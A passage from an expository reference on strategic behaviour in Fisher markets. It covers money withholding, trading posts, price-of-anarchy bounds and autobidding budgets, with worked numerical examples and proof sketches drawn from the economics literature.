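Doubling all of a buyer's weights now makes goods twice as valuable to that buyer relative to cash, whereas it changes nothing in the reporting game or the trading post. In the running market, buyer 1's weight of 10 on good 1 means that the whole of good 1 is worth 10 units of money to buyer 1.

### One good and two buyers

Suppose there is one good, which the two buyers value at $v_1$ and $v_2$. Its price is the money they bring, $p = s_1 + s_2$, and buyer 1's payoff is $v_1 s_1/(s_1+s_2) + B_1 - s_1$. One more unit of money gets buyer 1 extra goods worth $v_1(1-x_1)/p$ and costs one unit of cash. Unless the budget runs out first, each buyer stops where the two are equal:

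$$v_1(1 - x_1) = p, \qquad v_2(1 - x_2) = p.$$

The factor $1 - x_i$ is the same as in the trading post, because with one good the two games coincide. The shares add up to 1, so $p/v_1 + p/v_2 = 1$, which gives

$$p = \frac{v_1 v_2}{v_1 + v_2}, \qquad x_1 = \frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}, \qquad s_1 = \frac{v_1^2\, v_2}{(v_1+v_2)^2}.$$

If good 1 of the running market is sold on its own, to buyers with values 10 and 3 and budgets of 10 each, buyer 1 brings 1.78 and gets 77% of the good, and buyer 2 brings 0.53 and gets the rest. The price is 2.31, and the payoffs are 15.92 and 10.16. If both had brought their full budgets, the price would have been 20, each would have got half the good, and the payoffs would have been 5 and 1.5 (calculations made for this reference). Keeping money back makes both buyers much better off but cuts the seller's revenue from 20 to 2.31.

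### Why the gains have no limit

A buyer who brings less money still never gets better goods, but the money kept back now has value to the buyer, and it can be worth far more than the goods.

Mehta and colleagues give an example with one good and three buyers. Buyers 1 and 2 have 1 unit of money each and value the good at a large number $H$. Buyer 3 has 98 units of money but values the good at only 1. If all three bring all their money to the market, the price is 100, and buyer 3 pays 98 for an amount of the good worth 0.98 to them. If buyer 3 stays out of the market, they keep the 98, a payoff 100 times as large. A richer buyer 3 would gain by a larger factor.

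Such gains are possible only if the buyer would otherwise pay far more than the goods are worth. Suppose buyer $i$ gets utility $u_i$ by bringing the whole budget $B_i$. Withholding money cannot raise the utility from goods and saves at most $B_i$, so it multiplies the payoff by at most $1 + B_i/u_i$. This factor is at most 2 if the goods are worth at least what the buyer pays for them (derived for this reference). In the running market, buyer 1 can bring 3 units of money instead of 10 and still get all of good 1, which raises the payoff from 10 to 17.

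### The price of imperfect competition

To measure the effect on everyone, Mehta and colleagues add up the payoffs of buyers and sellers. The sellers' payoff is the money they receive. Payments only move money from one side to the other, so they cancel out, and total welfare is

$$W(s) = \sum_i u_i(x_i(s)) + \sum_i B_i.$$

The price of imperfect competition is $W$ at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by $W$ when all buyers bring all their money. The ratio doesn't use the best possible allocation as its baseline, because reaching that allocation could require redistribution that no market performs.

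The ratio is provably at least 1/2 for linear and Cobb-Douglas utilities and for CES utilities with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The proof depends on the lemma that no price rises if some buyers bring less money and nobody brings more.

For Cobb-Douglas utilities, this follows from the formula $p_j = \sum_i u_{ij} s_i$. For linear utilities, suppose some prices did rise, and consider the goods whose prices rose by the largest factor, $\lambda > 1$.

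1. Anyone who buys from this group now must have bought only from this group before. If they had bought some other good, it was at least as good a deal then. Its price has risen by less, so it would be a strictly better deal now.
2. These buyers' old money therefore all went to the group, so the group's old prices added up to at least that much.
3. They bring no more money now, yet they alone pay for the whole group, whose prices add up to $\lambda$ times the old total. They can't afford this.

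For $\rho$ strictly between 0 and 1, the Eisenberg-Gale program gives every buyer's quantity as

$$x_{ij} = \left(\frac{s_i\, u_{ij}}{p_j\, u_i^{\rho}}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}.$$

Because the supply is fixed, some buyer $i$ must still get at least as much as before of good $j$, the good whose price rose by the largest factor. By the formula, that buyer also gets at least as much of every other good, since no other price rose by a larger factor, and so the buyer's utility $u_i$ has not fallen. But $s_i$ is no higher, $u_i$ is no lower and $p_j$ is higher, so the formula gives the buyer less of good $j$ than before, which is a contradiction.

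The lemma fails for Leontief utilities. In the earlier Leontief market with budgets of 2/3 and 1/3, honest reports gave prices (1, 0). If buyer 1 brings only 1/3 of her 2/3, the prices become (1/3, 1/3), so the price of good 2 rises from 0 to 1/3 (calculation made for this reference).

The bound now follows from two options that every buyer has at a Nash equilibrium $s^*$. A buyer can keep all their money, for a payoff of at least $B_i$. Or they can bring all of it. The others bring at most their budgets, so by the lemma no price is higher than in the competitive equilibrium, and the buyer can afford their competitive bundle, with utility $\hat u_i$. The equilibrium payoff must be at least as good as either option, so it is at least their average. Adding up over buyers gives

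$$W(s^*) \ \ge\ \sum_i T_i(s^*) \ \ge\ \tfrac12 \sum_i \big(\hat u_i + B_i\big) = \tfrac12\, W(B).$$

The bound gets better when each buyer faces more competitors of the same type, as a later section explains.

### When withholding lowers welfare

Mehta and colleagues also give a family of markets in which strategic buyers lower welfare. The following example is one case, rescaled so that the supply of each good is 1. Buyers 1 and 2 each have 1 unit of money and want only good 1, which they both value at 9. Buyer 3 has about 11 units of money and values good 1 at 18 and good 2 at 60. Buyer 4 has 0.001 units of money and wants only good 2, at a value of 1.

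If all buyers bring their whole budgets, the prices of goods 1 and 2 are 3 and 10, and buyer 3 gets a third of good 1 and almost all of good 2. At the Nash equilibrium, buyer 3 brings only 0.24, still gets almost all of good 2, and leaves good 1 to buyers 1 and 2, who value it half as much as buyer 3 does. Welfare falls from 85.0 to 81.8, a ratio of 0.96 (calculated for this reference).

Buyer 3 gets good 2 for almost nothing. It doesn't bring more money to buy some of good 1 because the organiser would spend the extra money on good 2 first. Good 1 costs 2, and good 2 is worth 10/3 times as much to buyer 3, so the price of good 2 would have to rise to 6.67 before any money went to good 1.

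Other numbers can make the loss larger. If ten buyers have 1 unit each and value good 1 at 12, and buyer 3 has 25 units and weights (35, 17), the ratio is about 0.83 (calculation made for this reference). This is still well above 1/2, and Mehta and colleagues give no example that reaches their bound.

### Which benchmark?

Withholding can also raise welfare. In the example with one good and three buyers, buyers 1 and 2 get the whole good at the Nash equilibrium. With $H$ = 10,000, welfare is 10,100, compared with 301 when every buyer brings all their money. Mehta and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour can increase social welfare by an arbitrarily large factor.

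But the benchmark in this example is odd because buyer 3 pays 98 for something worth less than 1. A price-taker who values cash would not buy at that price.

Cole and colleagues describe the competitive equilibrium among price-takers who may keep cash. If $c_i$ is the cash that buyer $i$ keeps, the equilibrium solves

$$\max \sum_i \big(B_i \log u_i - c_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i \le \sum_j u_{ij} x_{ij} + c_i, \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le 1, \quad x_{ij}, c_i \ge 0.$$

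Buyer $i$'s term changes at the rate $B_i/u_i - 1$ as the buyer keeps more cash. Buyers therefore keep cash only when $u_i = B_i$, which means that spending a unit of money would bring them at most the one unit of utility they get by keeping it. Buyers who can get more than one unit of utility per unit of money spend everything.

With this benchmark, buyer 3 stays out, the price is 2, and the outcome is the same as the Nash equilibrium, so the gain in this example came entirely from the choice of benchmark.

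But a small change to the example restores the unlimited gain. Suppose buyer 3 values the good at 50 instead of 1. As a price-taker, buyer 3 buys until the price reaches 50, which leaves 4% of the good for buyers 1 and 2. As a strategic buyer, buyer 3 brings only 8 units of money to keep the price down to 10, and buyers 1 and 2 get 20%. If buyer 3 values the good at $A$ and has enough money, the price falls from $A$ to $\sqrt{2A}$, so buyers 1 and 2 get $\sqrt{A/2}$ times as much of the good, a factor that grows without limit as $A$ grows.

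The table compares both versions of the example. Its last column shows liquid welfare, the measure used in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, by Yiding Feng, Brendan Lucier and Aleksandrs Slivkins. Liquid welfare adds up the most each buyer would be able and willing to pay for their goods, which is the lower of the goods' value and the buyer's budget. All figures were calculated for this reference.

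| Buyer 3's value | Outcome | Price | Total welfare | Liquid welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone brings everything | 100 | 301 | 2.98 |
| 1 | Price-takers may keep cash | 2 | 10,100 | 2 |
| 1 | Nash equilibrium | 2 | 10,100 | 2 |
| 50 | Everyone brings everything | 100 | 349 | 51 |
| 50 | Price-takers may keep cash | 50 | 548 | 50 |
| 50 | Nash equilibrium | 10 | 2,140 | 42 |

When buyer 3 values the good at 50, withholding money nearly quadruples total welfare compared with price-taking buyers who may also keep cash, but it lowers liquid welfare from 50 to 42. The two measures move in opposite directions because buyers 1 and 2 value the good very highly but have only 1 unit of money each. Total welfare includes all the utility they gain when a rich buyer holds back, while liquid welfare counts each of them as 1 however much of the good they get. Which measure is better depends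 on whether the large value $H$ reflects a real need or is just a large number in a model.

In less extreme markets, too, the choice of benchmark can determine whether the Nash equilibrium looks better or worse. If we consider only good 1 of the running market, total welfare is 28.4 at the Nash equilibrium, compared with 26.5 if both buyers bring all their money and 30 if price-takers may keep cash, since buyer 1 then gets the whole good at a price of 10 (calculations made for this reference).

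Mehta and colleagues' proof of the bound of 1/2 does not cover the second benchmark. The proof shows that a buyer can afford the bundle they would get if everyone brought all their money. Price-takers who keep cash push prices below what they would be in that case, so they may get better bundles.

### When an equilibrium exists

For Cobb-Douglas utilities, Mehta and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if at least two buyers want each good. The proof first requires every buyer to bring at least a small amount of money $\varepsilon$, which makes payoffs continuous. Each buyer's payoff is also concave in the money they bring, so a standard theorem provides an equilibrium. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, no price can fall to zero. If a good became almost free, some buyer who holds at most half of it would gain more than one unit of utility by bringing one more unit of money. The equilibria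 therefore approach an equilibrium of the original game.

Buyers who don't bring their whole budget stop where

$$u_i \sum_j u_{ij}(1 - x_{ij}) = s_i.$$

In the Cobb-Douglas version of the running market, let a bundle with one unit of each good be worth 13, as in the linear version. Each buyer then brings 2.69 of their 10 units of money. Both get the same goods as in the competitive equilibrium, and each buyer's payoff rises from 7.57 to 14.89. Welfare doesn't change, but the sellers' revenue drops from 20 to 5.38 (calculations made for this reference).

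With linear utilities, an equilibrium need not exist, as Mehta and colleagues show for two buyers with budgets of 4 and weights (1, 2) and (1, 1). The running market also has no equilibrium in which each buyer brings a definite amount of money. If each buyer gets only their favourite good, at least one of them can bring slightly less and still get all of it. If buyer 2 also buys some of good 1, buyer 1 must have brought less than 0.3 times as much money as buyer 2. One more unit of money would then be worth at least 2.5 units of utility to buyer 1, so buyer 1 would bring more. The same argument applies with the roles reversed (derived for this reference).

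Suppose instead that in each round, both buyers bring whatever amount is best for them given what the other brought in the previous round. Starting from 10, each brings 3, then 0.9, then 0.27, then 0.08. Each then expects to be able to buy some of the other's favourite good cheaply as well, so each brings 0.95, and the decline begins again. Because the buyers always bring equal amounts, each always gets their favourite good and welfare never changes, although the sellers receive almost nothing (calculations made for this reference).

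Mehta and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this kind of repeated play in any linear market. Let $M$ be the largest budget and $\phi$ the smallest amount of money that a buyer can bring. Average welfare over the rounds is at least a constant times $1/\log(M/\phi)$ of the welfare when all buyers bring their full budgets. A buyer whose payoff is far below the competitive utility $\hat u_i$ multiplies the money they bring, and one whose payoff is far below $B_i$ divides it. Either way, the buyer reaches an amount that gives a reasonable payoff within about $\log(M/\phi)$ rounds. This worst-case guarantee is weak when buyers can bring very small sums.

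### The trading post with valued cash

In the trading post, almost all welfare can be lost when buyers value cash. Mehta and colleagues give an example with three buyers, here with budgets of 100, 100 and 1. Let $h$ be a very large number. Buyer 1 values good 1 at $1/h$ and doesn't want good 2. Buyer 2 values good 1 at $h^2$ and good 2 at $h$. Buyer 3 wants only good 2, which it values at $h^3$.

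If cash is worthless, buyer 1 bids all 100 units on good 1. Buyer 2 has to bid everything on good 1 to compete, which leaves good 2 to buyer 3. If cash has value, buyer 1 bids next to nothing. Buyer 2 can then get almost all of good 1 with a tiny bid and puts the rest of the budget on good 2, where buyer 3 has only 1 unit of money. Buyer 3's share of good 2 falls to about 1%. Welfare also falls to about 1% of its previous level, because almost all of it came from buyer 3. As the budgets of buyers 1 and 2 grow, this ratio approaches zero.

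Mehta and colleagues compare this outcome with the same trading post when cash is worthless. The loss is just as large if the comparison is instead with price-takers who may keep cash. Those price-takers would spend 100 on good 1 and 1 on good 2, and buyer 3 would get all of good 2 (calculation made for this report).

The money-withholding game prevents this because buyer 2 can't choose where the money goes. The organiser spends buyer 2's money on good 1 until that good costs $h$ times as much as good 2, and buyer 2 doesn't have enough money to raise the price that far. The same rule discouraged the rich buyer from buying good 1 in the earlier example, so it protects poor buyers in one market but leaves a good with the wrong buyers in another.

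### Advertisers who choose a budget for their software

In Feng and colleagues' model, each advertiser gives the bidding software a budget and, optionally, a maximum bid per click. The software then bids in first-price auctions until it reaches a pacing equilibrium, which is the competitive equilibrium for the stated budgets and maximum bids when buyers take prices as given and may keep cash. Advertisers' real preferences can be more complicated, with diminishing returns to clicks and a rising cost of spending money, which they could have used on another platform. If advertisers have linear utilities and can state only a budget, the model is the money-withholding game.

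*Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* shows that the link between pacing and competitive equilibrium can break down when each auction sells several ranked advertising slots instead of one.

Feng and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists when there is a single item, but maximum bids can produce many equilibria. For two advertisers with values of 10 and 3 and enough money, the equilibrium price can be anything from 2.31, the price in the money-withholding game, to 10. For example, if advertiser 2 sets a maximum bid of 3 and no budget limit, advertiser 1 can no longer lower the price by bringing less money, and pays 3 for the whole item. Advertiser 1 then gains 7 instead of 5.92, because advertiser 2 no longer takes part of the item (calculations made for this reference).

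Their main theorem is that every equilibrium in definite strategies achieves at least half of the best possible liquid welfare. The share can be as low as half even with one item. Advertiser 1 has 1 unit of money and an enormous value for the item, while advertiser 2 has plenty of money and a value of 1. If both report truthfully, advertiser 1 buys the whole item for 1, and liquid welfare is 1. Giving advertiser 1 a tiny fraction of the item and advertiser 2 the rest would raise liquid welfare to almost 2.

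In a check made for this reference, the bound of one half failed with several goods. Suppose buyers 1 and 2 have 5 units of money each and want only good 1, which they value at 1,000. Buyer 3 has 30 units and values good 1 at 20 and good 2 at 4. Buyer 4 has 0.01 units and values only good 2, at 1. In equilibrium, buyers 1, 2 and 4 bring all their money and buyer 3 brings 0.19, so the prices are (10, 0.2). Buyer 3 gets 95% of good 2 and gains 3.61 after paying for it. To get some of good 1 too, buyer 3 would do best to bring 5.49, but would then gain only 3.01. A maximum bid wouldn't help, because Feng and colleagues show that a budget alone always does at least as well.

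Liquid welfare in this equilibrium is 13.8. Giving buyers 1 and 2 half a percent of good 1 each and buyer 3 nearly everything else would raise it to 33.8, 2.4 times as much. The proof fails where it bounds what a buyer is missing by the prices of goods that the buyer already holds. Buyer 3 is missing good 1 and holds none of it. This problem doesn't arise with a single good.

Feng and colleagues' weaker bound, a quarter of the best liquid welfare, does hold. They prove it for equilibria whether or not advertisers randomise. Suppose a buyer brings exactly what their bundle in the best allocation would cost if they were absent from the market. Their money raises the prices by at most the amount they bring, so the bundle costs at most twice as much as before, and they can afford half of it. If this isn't worth doing, either the buyer is already doing well or prices are high, which means others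 are paying a lot. Adding up both cases over all buyers gives the factor of 4. Unlike the bound of Mehta and colleagues, it holds against every allocation, so it also covers the benchmark in which price-takers keep cash.

Budgets matter more than maximum bids. Feng and colleagues show that if advertisers can state only a maximum bid, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers. In their example, many advertisers have small budgets and huge values for an item, and two others usually outbid them but occasionally drop out. The small advertisers can't risk a higher bid, because when the other two drop out, a small advertiser could win the whole item and overspend. If they could state their budgets, they could bid high and let the software stop before they overspent.

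*Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026) studies bidders who have no budgets and know each other's values. Each bidder chooses one number by which to scale down all their bids. An equilibrium may not exist even with two bidders and two items, but any equilibrium that exists achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible welfare. Because bidders control only the size of their bids and cannot overspend, they avoid the large losses of the previous example.

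## How much welfare misreporting and bidding cost

In the running market, both buyers get a utility of 10 at the competitive equilibrium, and no allocation gives them more than 20 in total. The trading post gives them 16.77 in total, and the worst equilibrium of the reporting game gives them 17.55. Strategic behaviour accounts for the whole shortfall because the competitive allocation here is also the best one. In many markets the two differ, and a competitive equilibrium falls far short of the highest total even when everybody is honest, so we need separate measures. The price of imperfect competition, used above for buyers who value cash, compares a Nash equilibrium with the competitive one. The price of anarchy compares it with the best allocation by dividing the best achievable welfare by welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium, and its value depends heavily on how we measure welfare.

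### Adding up utilities

The sum of the buyers' utilities can mislead as a measure of the welfare lost to manipulation, because it depends on the units of each buyer's utility. Suppose two buyers with budgets of 1 and 99 want a single good, which the first values at 1,000 and the second at 1. Both spend their whole budgets, so the first buyer gets 1% of the good. Total utility is about 11, compared with 1,000 if the first buyer got the whole good, even though neither buyer has manipulated anything (calculation made for this reference). The ratio is so large because utility weights can be any size, while only budgets determine the allocation here.

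Brânzei and colleagues therefore normalise utilities so that owning every good is worth an amount proportional to the buyer's budget. Linear and Cobb-Douglas buyers whose weights add up to 1 each value the whole supply at 1, so their budgets must all be equal.

With this normalisation, they find that the price of anarchy of the reporting game is of order $n$ for Leontief buyers, so doubling the number of buyers can double the loss. The price of anarchy is of order $\sqrt n$ for Cobb-Douglas buyers, and for linear buyers they show only that it lies between these two rates.

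Their example for $\sqrt n$ has $m$ goods and $m^2 + m$ buyers with one unit of money each. Of these buyers, $m$ are specialists, who each want a different good and value it at 1. The other $m^2$ are generalists, who value every good at $1/m$. If everyone is honest, the generalists' money evens out the prices, so every good costs $m+1$. A specialist gets $1/(m+1)$ of their good. A generalist gets the same quantity, but it is worth only $1/m$ as much to them. Each group's utilities add up to $m/(m+1)$, for a total of

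$$\frac{2m}{m+1} < 2.$$

Giving each good to its specialist would bring the total to $m$. With 10 goods and 110 buyers, that is 10 rather than 1.82, or about 5.5 times as much (calculated for this reference).

Brânzei and colleagues derive a bad equilibrium from this market using Adsul and colleagues' result that some Nash equilibrium always gives the same payoffs as honest reporting. In this market, honest reports are themselves an equilibrium. If one buyer changes their report, the remaining generalists move money between the goods until the prices are equal again, so no buyer can lower a price. The same spending is also an equilibrium of the trading post. Both equilibria were checked for this reference.

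The loss of order $\sqrt n$ therefore comes from the competitive equilibrium itself, and misreporting adds nothing to it in this market. The generalists hold most of the money and so buy most of the goods. Whether this counts as a loss is also debatable, since the allocation with the highest total welfare leaves 100 of the 110 buyers with nothing.

The Leontief result is different because misreporting can cause the whole loss. Suppose $n$ buyers with equal budgets each want only one good, and no two want the same one. If they report honestly, each gets all of their good, for a total utility of $n$. If they all report needing every good equally, which is always an equilibrium for Leontief buyers, each gets $1/n$ of every good and the total is 1. Honest reports are also an equilibrium here, so the buyers would stay in the bad one only because none of them can gain by changing their report alone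 (calculation made for this reference).

### Closing the gap for linear buyers

Two later results by Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta help close the gap between $\sqrt n$ and $n$ for linear buyers. One is that every Nash equilibrium of either game is proportional, meaning that buyer $i$ gets at least a fraction $B_i/B$ of the utility they would get from owning everything, where $B$ is the total money.

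In the reporting game, an honest report secures this. The fraction $B_i/B$ of every good costs exactly $B_i$ at any prices, so an honest buyer gets a bundle at least that good. In the trading post, a buyer can divide their money over the goods in the same proportions as the others' combined bids, which buys the fraction $B_i/B$ of each good. Buyers in a Nash equilibrium can't be doing worse than they would with these simple strategies. (Proportionality for the trading post assumes that utility is concave and strictly increasing.)

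With normalised utilities, each buyer then gets at least $1/n$, so the total is at least 1. The total can't exceed $n$, so the price of anarchy is at most $n$. Brânzei and colleagues' proof of this bound wrongly assumes that the best total is at most the sum of every buyer's highest weight, which fails if one buyer gets several goods. Proportionality gives the same bound without that assumption.

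The other result is an inequality from the proof in the next part. Let $\tilde u_i$ be buyer $i$'s utility in a Nash equilibrium and $u_i^*$ their utility in any other allocation. With equal budgets,

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i^*}{\tilde u_i} \le 2n.$$

Now let $u^*$ come from the allocation with the highest total $W^*$, and let $\tilde W$ be the total in the Nash equilibrium. Since no $u_i^*$ exceeds 1, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

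$$(W^*)^2 \le \sum_i \frac{u_i^*}{\tilde u_i}\cdot \sum_i u_i^*\,\tilde u_i \le 2n\,\tilde W.$$

The ratio $W^*/\tilde W$ is therefore at most $2n/W^*$. It is also at most $W^*$, because $\tilde W$ is at least 1. The smaller of these two bounds is always at most $\sqrt{2n}$, so the price of anarchy for linear buyers is of order $\sqrt n$, as it is for Cobb-Douglas buyers (derived for this reference).

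The same argument applies to honest buyers with $n$ in place of $2n$, so the competitive equilibrium loses at most a factor of $\sqrt n$ in welfare. Strategic behaviour raises this bound by a factor of only $\sqrt 2$.

Zhang had already proved the rate for the trading post with linear buyers in *The efficiency and fairness of a fixed budget resource allocation game*. Brânzei and colleagues observed that Zhang's method works for any concave utilities and used it for Cobb-Douglas buyers, whose reports are the same as bids.

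Such losses seem to be rare in ordinary markets. In simulations by Feldman and colleagues, equilibria of the trading post reached at least 90% of the highest possible total utility, however many users shared the computers. The worst-off user had at least 65% of the best-off user's utility. Large losses require a large group of buyers with plenty of money who hardly care which goods they get, competing with a few who care a lot.

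### A measure that isolates strategy

Nash social welfare, the budget-weighted geometric mean of utilities, avoids both difficulties. Doubling one buyer's weights multiplies it by the same factor in every allocation, so ratios don't change and utilities don't need to be normalised. The competitive allocation maximises it, so the ratio is always exactly 1 when buyers report honestly, and a ratio above 1 measures the welfare lost to strategic behaviour. In the market with specialists and generalists, the ratio for the equilibrium above is 1. The allocation with the highest total utility has a Nash social welfare of zero, because the generalists get nothing.

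In the running market, the ratio is 1.18 at the worst equilibrium of the reporting game and 1.19 in the trading post (calculations made for this reference). Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta prove that with linear utilities the ratio never exceeds 2 in either game and can come close to 1.445.

A modest average loss can hide a large individual one. In Adsul and colleagues' example with three goods and budgets (7, 3), honest reporting gives payoffs of (8, 7), and one equilibrium gives (9.14, 3). Buyer 2 loses 57% of their utility, but the ratio is only 1.17 because buyer 2 has less weight and buyer 1 gains. Buyer 2's only protection here is proportionality, which guarantees them 30% of the value they would get from owning everything. That value is 10, so their payoff of 3 is exactly the guaranteed minimum (calculations made for this reference).

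### Why linear misreports cost at most a factor of 2

The proof depends on how much one buyer can raise prices. When buyer $i$ alone changes their report, some prices may rise. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta show that these increases add up to at most $B_i$:

1. Consider any other buyer who now spends money on goods that have become more expensive. Before the change, this buyer must have spent everything on goods in that group. Any good outside it that was worth buying then has not gone up in price, so it would now be strictly better value.
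2. The old prices of the group therefore added up to at least the budgets of all these buyers.
3. The new prices add up to at most those same budgets plus $B_i$, since nobody else buys from the group.

In the running market, buyer 1's report of (5, 15) raises the price of good 2 by 5, well below the limit of 10.

The bound of 2 comes from comparing each buyer's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, where prices are $\tilde p$, with what they could get by switching to an honest report. The argument below slightly simplifies the original.

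1. Let $p^i$ be the prices after buyer $i$ alone switches to honesty, and let $c_i = \sum_j x^*_{ij}\, p^i_j$ be the cost at those prices of the bundle $x_i^*$ that buyer $i$ would get in the competitive equilibrium. With a budget of $B_i$, the buyer can afford the fraction $B_i/c_i$ of that bundle, or all of it if $c_i$ is lower than the budget.
2. An honest buyer gets the best affordable bundle, and with linear utilities a fraction of a bundle is worth the same fraction of its utility. Since the switch can't pay in a Nash equilibrium, $\tilde u_i \ge (B_i/c_i)\, u_i^*$, which we can write as $B_i\, u_i^*/\tilde u_i \le c_i$.
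3. Because buyer $i$ raises prices by at most $B_i$ in total, $c_i$ is at most $B_i + \sum_j x^*_{ij}\,\tilde p_j$.
4. Add this up over all buyers. Their competitive bundles together contain one unit of each good, which costs $B$ at the prices $\tilde p$. Hence

$$\sum_i B_i\,\frac{u_i^*}{\tilde u_i} \le 2B.$$

5. The weighted average of the ratios $u_i^*/\tilde u_i$ is therefore at most 2. A geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding average, so the ratio of the two Nash social welfares is also at most 2.

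Steps 1 to 4 don't use the fact that $x^*$ is competitive, so they hold for any allocation. This is why the inequality also settled the question about the sum of utilities.

If no buyer could affect prices, the extra $B_i$ in step 3 would disappear and the bound would be 1. A worst case near 2 would require that almost every buyer could raise the cost of their own competitive bundle by their entire budget. The worst known example falls short of this.

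### A market that loses 31%

The example that gives 1.445 has $n+1$ goods and $n+2$ buyers, and each buyer has one unit of money. The first $k$ buyers each want only their own good. Buyers $k+1$ to $n$ each value their own good at 1 and also value the first $k$ goods very slightly. The last two buyers share the last good. In the competitive equilibrium, every buyer gets a utility of 1.

Buyers $k+1$ to $n$ can each get their own good for much less than a full unit of money, because hardly anyone else wants it. They report preferences that put only $2/n$ on their own good and spread the rest over the first $k$ goods. They value those goods very little, but they gain slightly from buying them and nothing from leftover money. Their spending raises the price of each of the first $k$ goods to about $n/k$, so the buyers who really want those goods get only about $k/n$ of a unit each. Buyers $k+1$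 to $n$ can't put less than $2/n$ on their own goods, because buyer $n+1$ has a weak interest in those goods and would start buying them.

As $n$ grows, the ratio approaches $(n/k)^{k/n}$, which reaches its maximum of $e^{1/e} \approx 1.445$ when $k$ is about $n/e$. With 100 goods of the first two kinds and $k = 37$, the 37 buyers get a utility of 0.37 instead of 1, everyone else is as well off as before, and the ratio is 1.43 (calculated for this reference). Almost the same bids form an equilibrium of the trading post, so the same lower bound holds there.

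In this example, buyers who are already satisfied reduce welfare by spending their remaining money on goods they barely want. They do so only because the Fisher model assumes that leftover cash is worthless.

### Why Leontief reports are so much worse

In the market where each of $n$ Leontief buyers wants only their own good, uniform reports lower everyone's utility from 1 to $1/n$, so the ratio of Nash social welfares is $n$. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta prove that the ratio can't be higher, because proportionality gives buyer $i$ at least $B_i/B$ of their highest possible utility, and the budget-weighted geometric mean of the factors $B/B_i$ is at most $n$.

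The proof for linear reports breaks down at the step that limits price changes. Suppose there are ten such buyers with one unit of money each. If they all submit uniform reports, we can set every price to 1. If buyer 1 instead reports honestly that they want only good 1, the other nine still demand equal amounts of everything. Goods 2 to 10 are then in excess supply, so their prices fall to zero and the price of good 1 rises from 1 to 10. Buyer 1 still gets only a tenth of good 1 (calculation made for this reference), because the other buyers' reports commit them to buying it at any price, although they have no use for it.

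The loss grows gradually between these extremes. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta note that for CES utilities with negative $\rho$, the loss in a modified version of this example increases as $\rho$ falls towards the Leontief limit.

The same pattern would not be an equilibrium in the trading post. If all ten buyers bid 0.1 on every good, buyer 1 gets a tenth of good 1. Buyer 1 could get 53% of it by moving all their money there, because the other buyers' bids would stay the same (calculation made for this reference).

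### The trading post's guarantee

Fixed bids also make the proof of the factor 2 simpler and more general. Suppose buyer $i$ withdraws all their bids and places new ones that win a fraction $1/\beta_i$ of every quantity in their competitive bundle, with $\beta_i$ as low as the budget allows. The other buyers' bids stay fixed, so buyer $i$'s money can raise prices by at most $B_i$ in total. This bound replaces the argument about how other buyers respond, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

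The result holds for every concave utility function, provided at least two buyers want each good, because a fraction $1/\beta_i$ of a bundle always gives at least that fraction of the bundle's utility. The bound of 2 also applies when Cobb-Douglas buyers report their utilities, because they play the same game whether they bid or report.

The trading post does even better for Leontief buyers, whose equilibrium utilities exactly equal their competitive utilities if all competitive prices are positive. At a competitive allocation, a Leontief buyer holds goods in the right proportions, so moving money from one good to another leaves the buyer with too little of the first and a useless surplus of the second. In the earlier example where two buyers need the goods in amounts (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), both get a utility of 1 in the trading post, while misreporting leaves each with 3/4 (calculated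 for this reference).

When some competitive price is zero, the trading post needs the minimum bid to have an equilibrium. In the modified game, any bid below a small amount $\Delta$ counts as zero, and the loss is small.

1. A Leontief buyer who has more of a good than they can use would move money away from it, so in equilibrium they must already be bidding exactly $\Delta$ on it.
2. With $m$ goods, a buyer therefore wastes at most $(m-1)\Delta$. If the smallest budget is 1 and $\Delta$ is below $\epsilon/m^2$, no bundle that the buyer could afford at the resulting prices is worth more than $1+\epsilon$ times what they have.
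3. At any prices that add up to $B$, the competitive bundles together cost $B$. By the same averaging as in the proof for linear reports, the best bundles that buyers can afford at those prices have a Nash social welfare at least as high as the competitive one. The buyers are within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of those bundles, so the ratio is at most $1+\epsilon$.

With 10 goods, a guarantee of 1% requires a minimum bid of only 0.01% of the smallest budget. A minimum bid also gives an equilibrium to the earlier two-buyer market that had none, where the buyers need the goods in amounts (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). Both buyers bid $\Delta$ on good 2 and the rest on good 1, so each gets half of each good. Their utilities are 1 and 0.56, the same as in the competitive equilibrium (calculations made for this reference). Plaut points out that the result covers every equilibrium of the modified game.

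### Bidding on behalf of other people

The charity Feeding America gives each of its food banks artificial money equal to the number of people it serves. Food banks use the money to bid for truckloads of donated food, and the highest bidder wins each load. Aggarwal, Mertzanidis and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Delegated Bidding*, compare this auction with a trading post that uses the same budgets. They measure the welfare of the people who eat the food, and assume that each food bank divides its food to maximise the same measure of welfare among its own clients.

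The Nash social welfare of all the clients is at least half of its maximum in the trading post, but there is no such bound for the auction. Suppose there are as many food banks as goods, the food banks have equal budgets, and each bids its whole budget on a different good. This is an equilibrium, since nobody can outbid anyone else. But if one food bank serves two people who want entirely different goods, one of them gets nothing, and the Nash social welfare is zero. In a trading post, that food bank could buy some of what each person wants.

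The auction in this example also leaves the worst-off client with a utility of zero, so its loss by that measure is unbounded too. The trading post's loss for the worst-off client is at most $2\ell$, where $\ell$ measures how concentrated people's values are on a few goods. It is 1 if everyone values all goods equally, and can be as high as the number of goods. The same limit applies to the clients' total utility, and by either measure the loss can reach the order of $\sqrt\ell$. In the example for total utility, a few people who each want particular goods compete with a very large food bank whose clients like everything equally. As in the market with specialists and generalists, the large food bank gets nearly everything because of its budget, not clever bidding. The auction's loss in total utility can also reach the order of $\sqrt\ell$, and Aggarwal and colleagues leave open whether the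 auction or the trading post does better by this measure.

### Paying for honesty with unallocated goods

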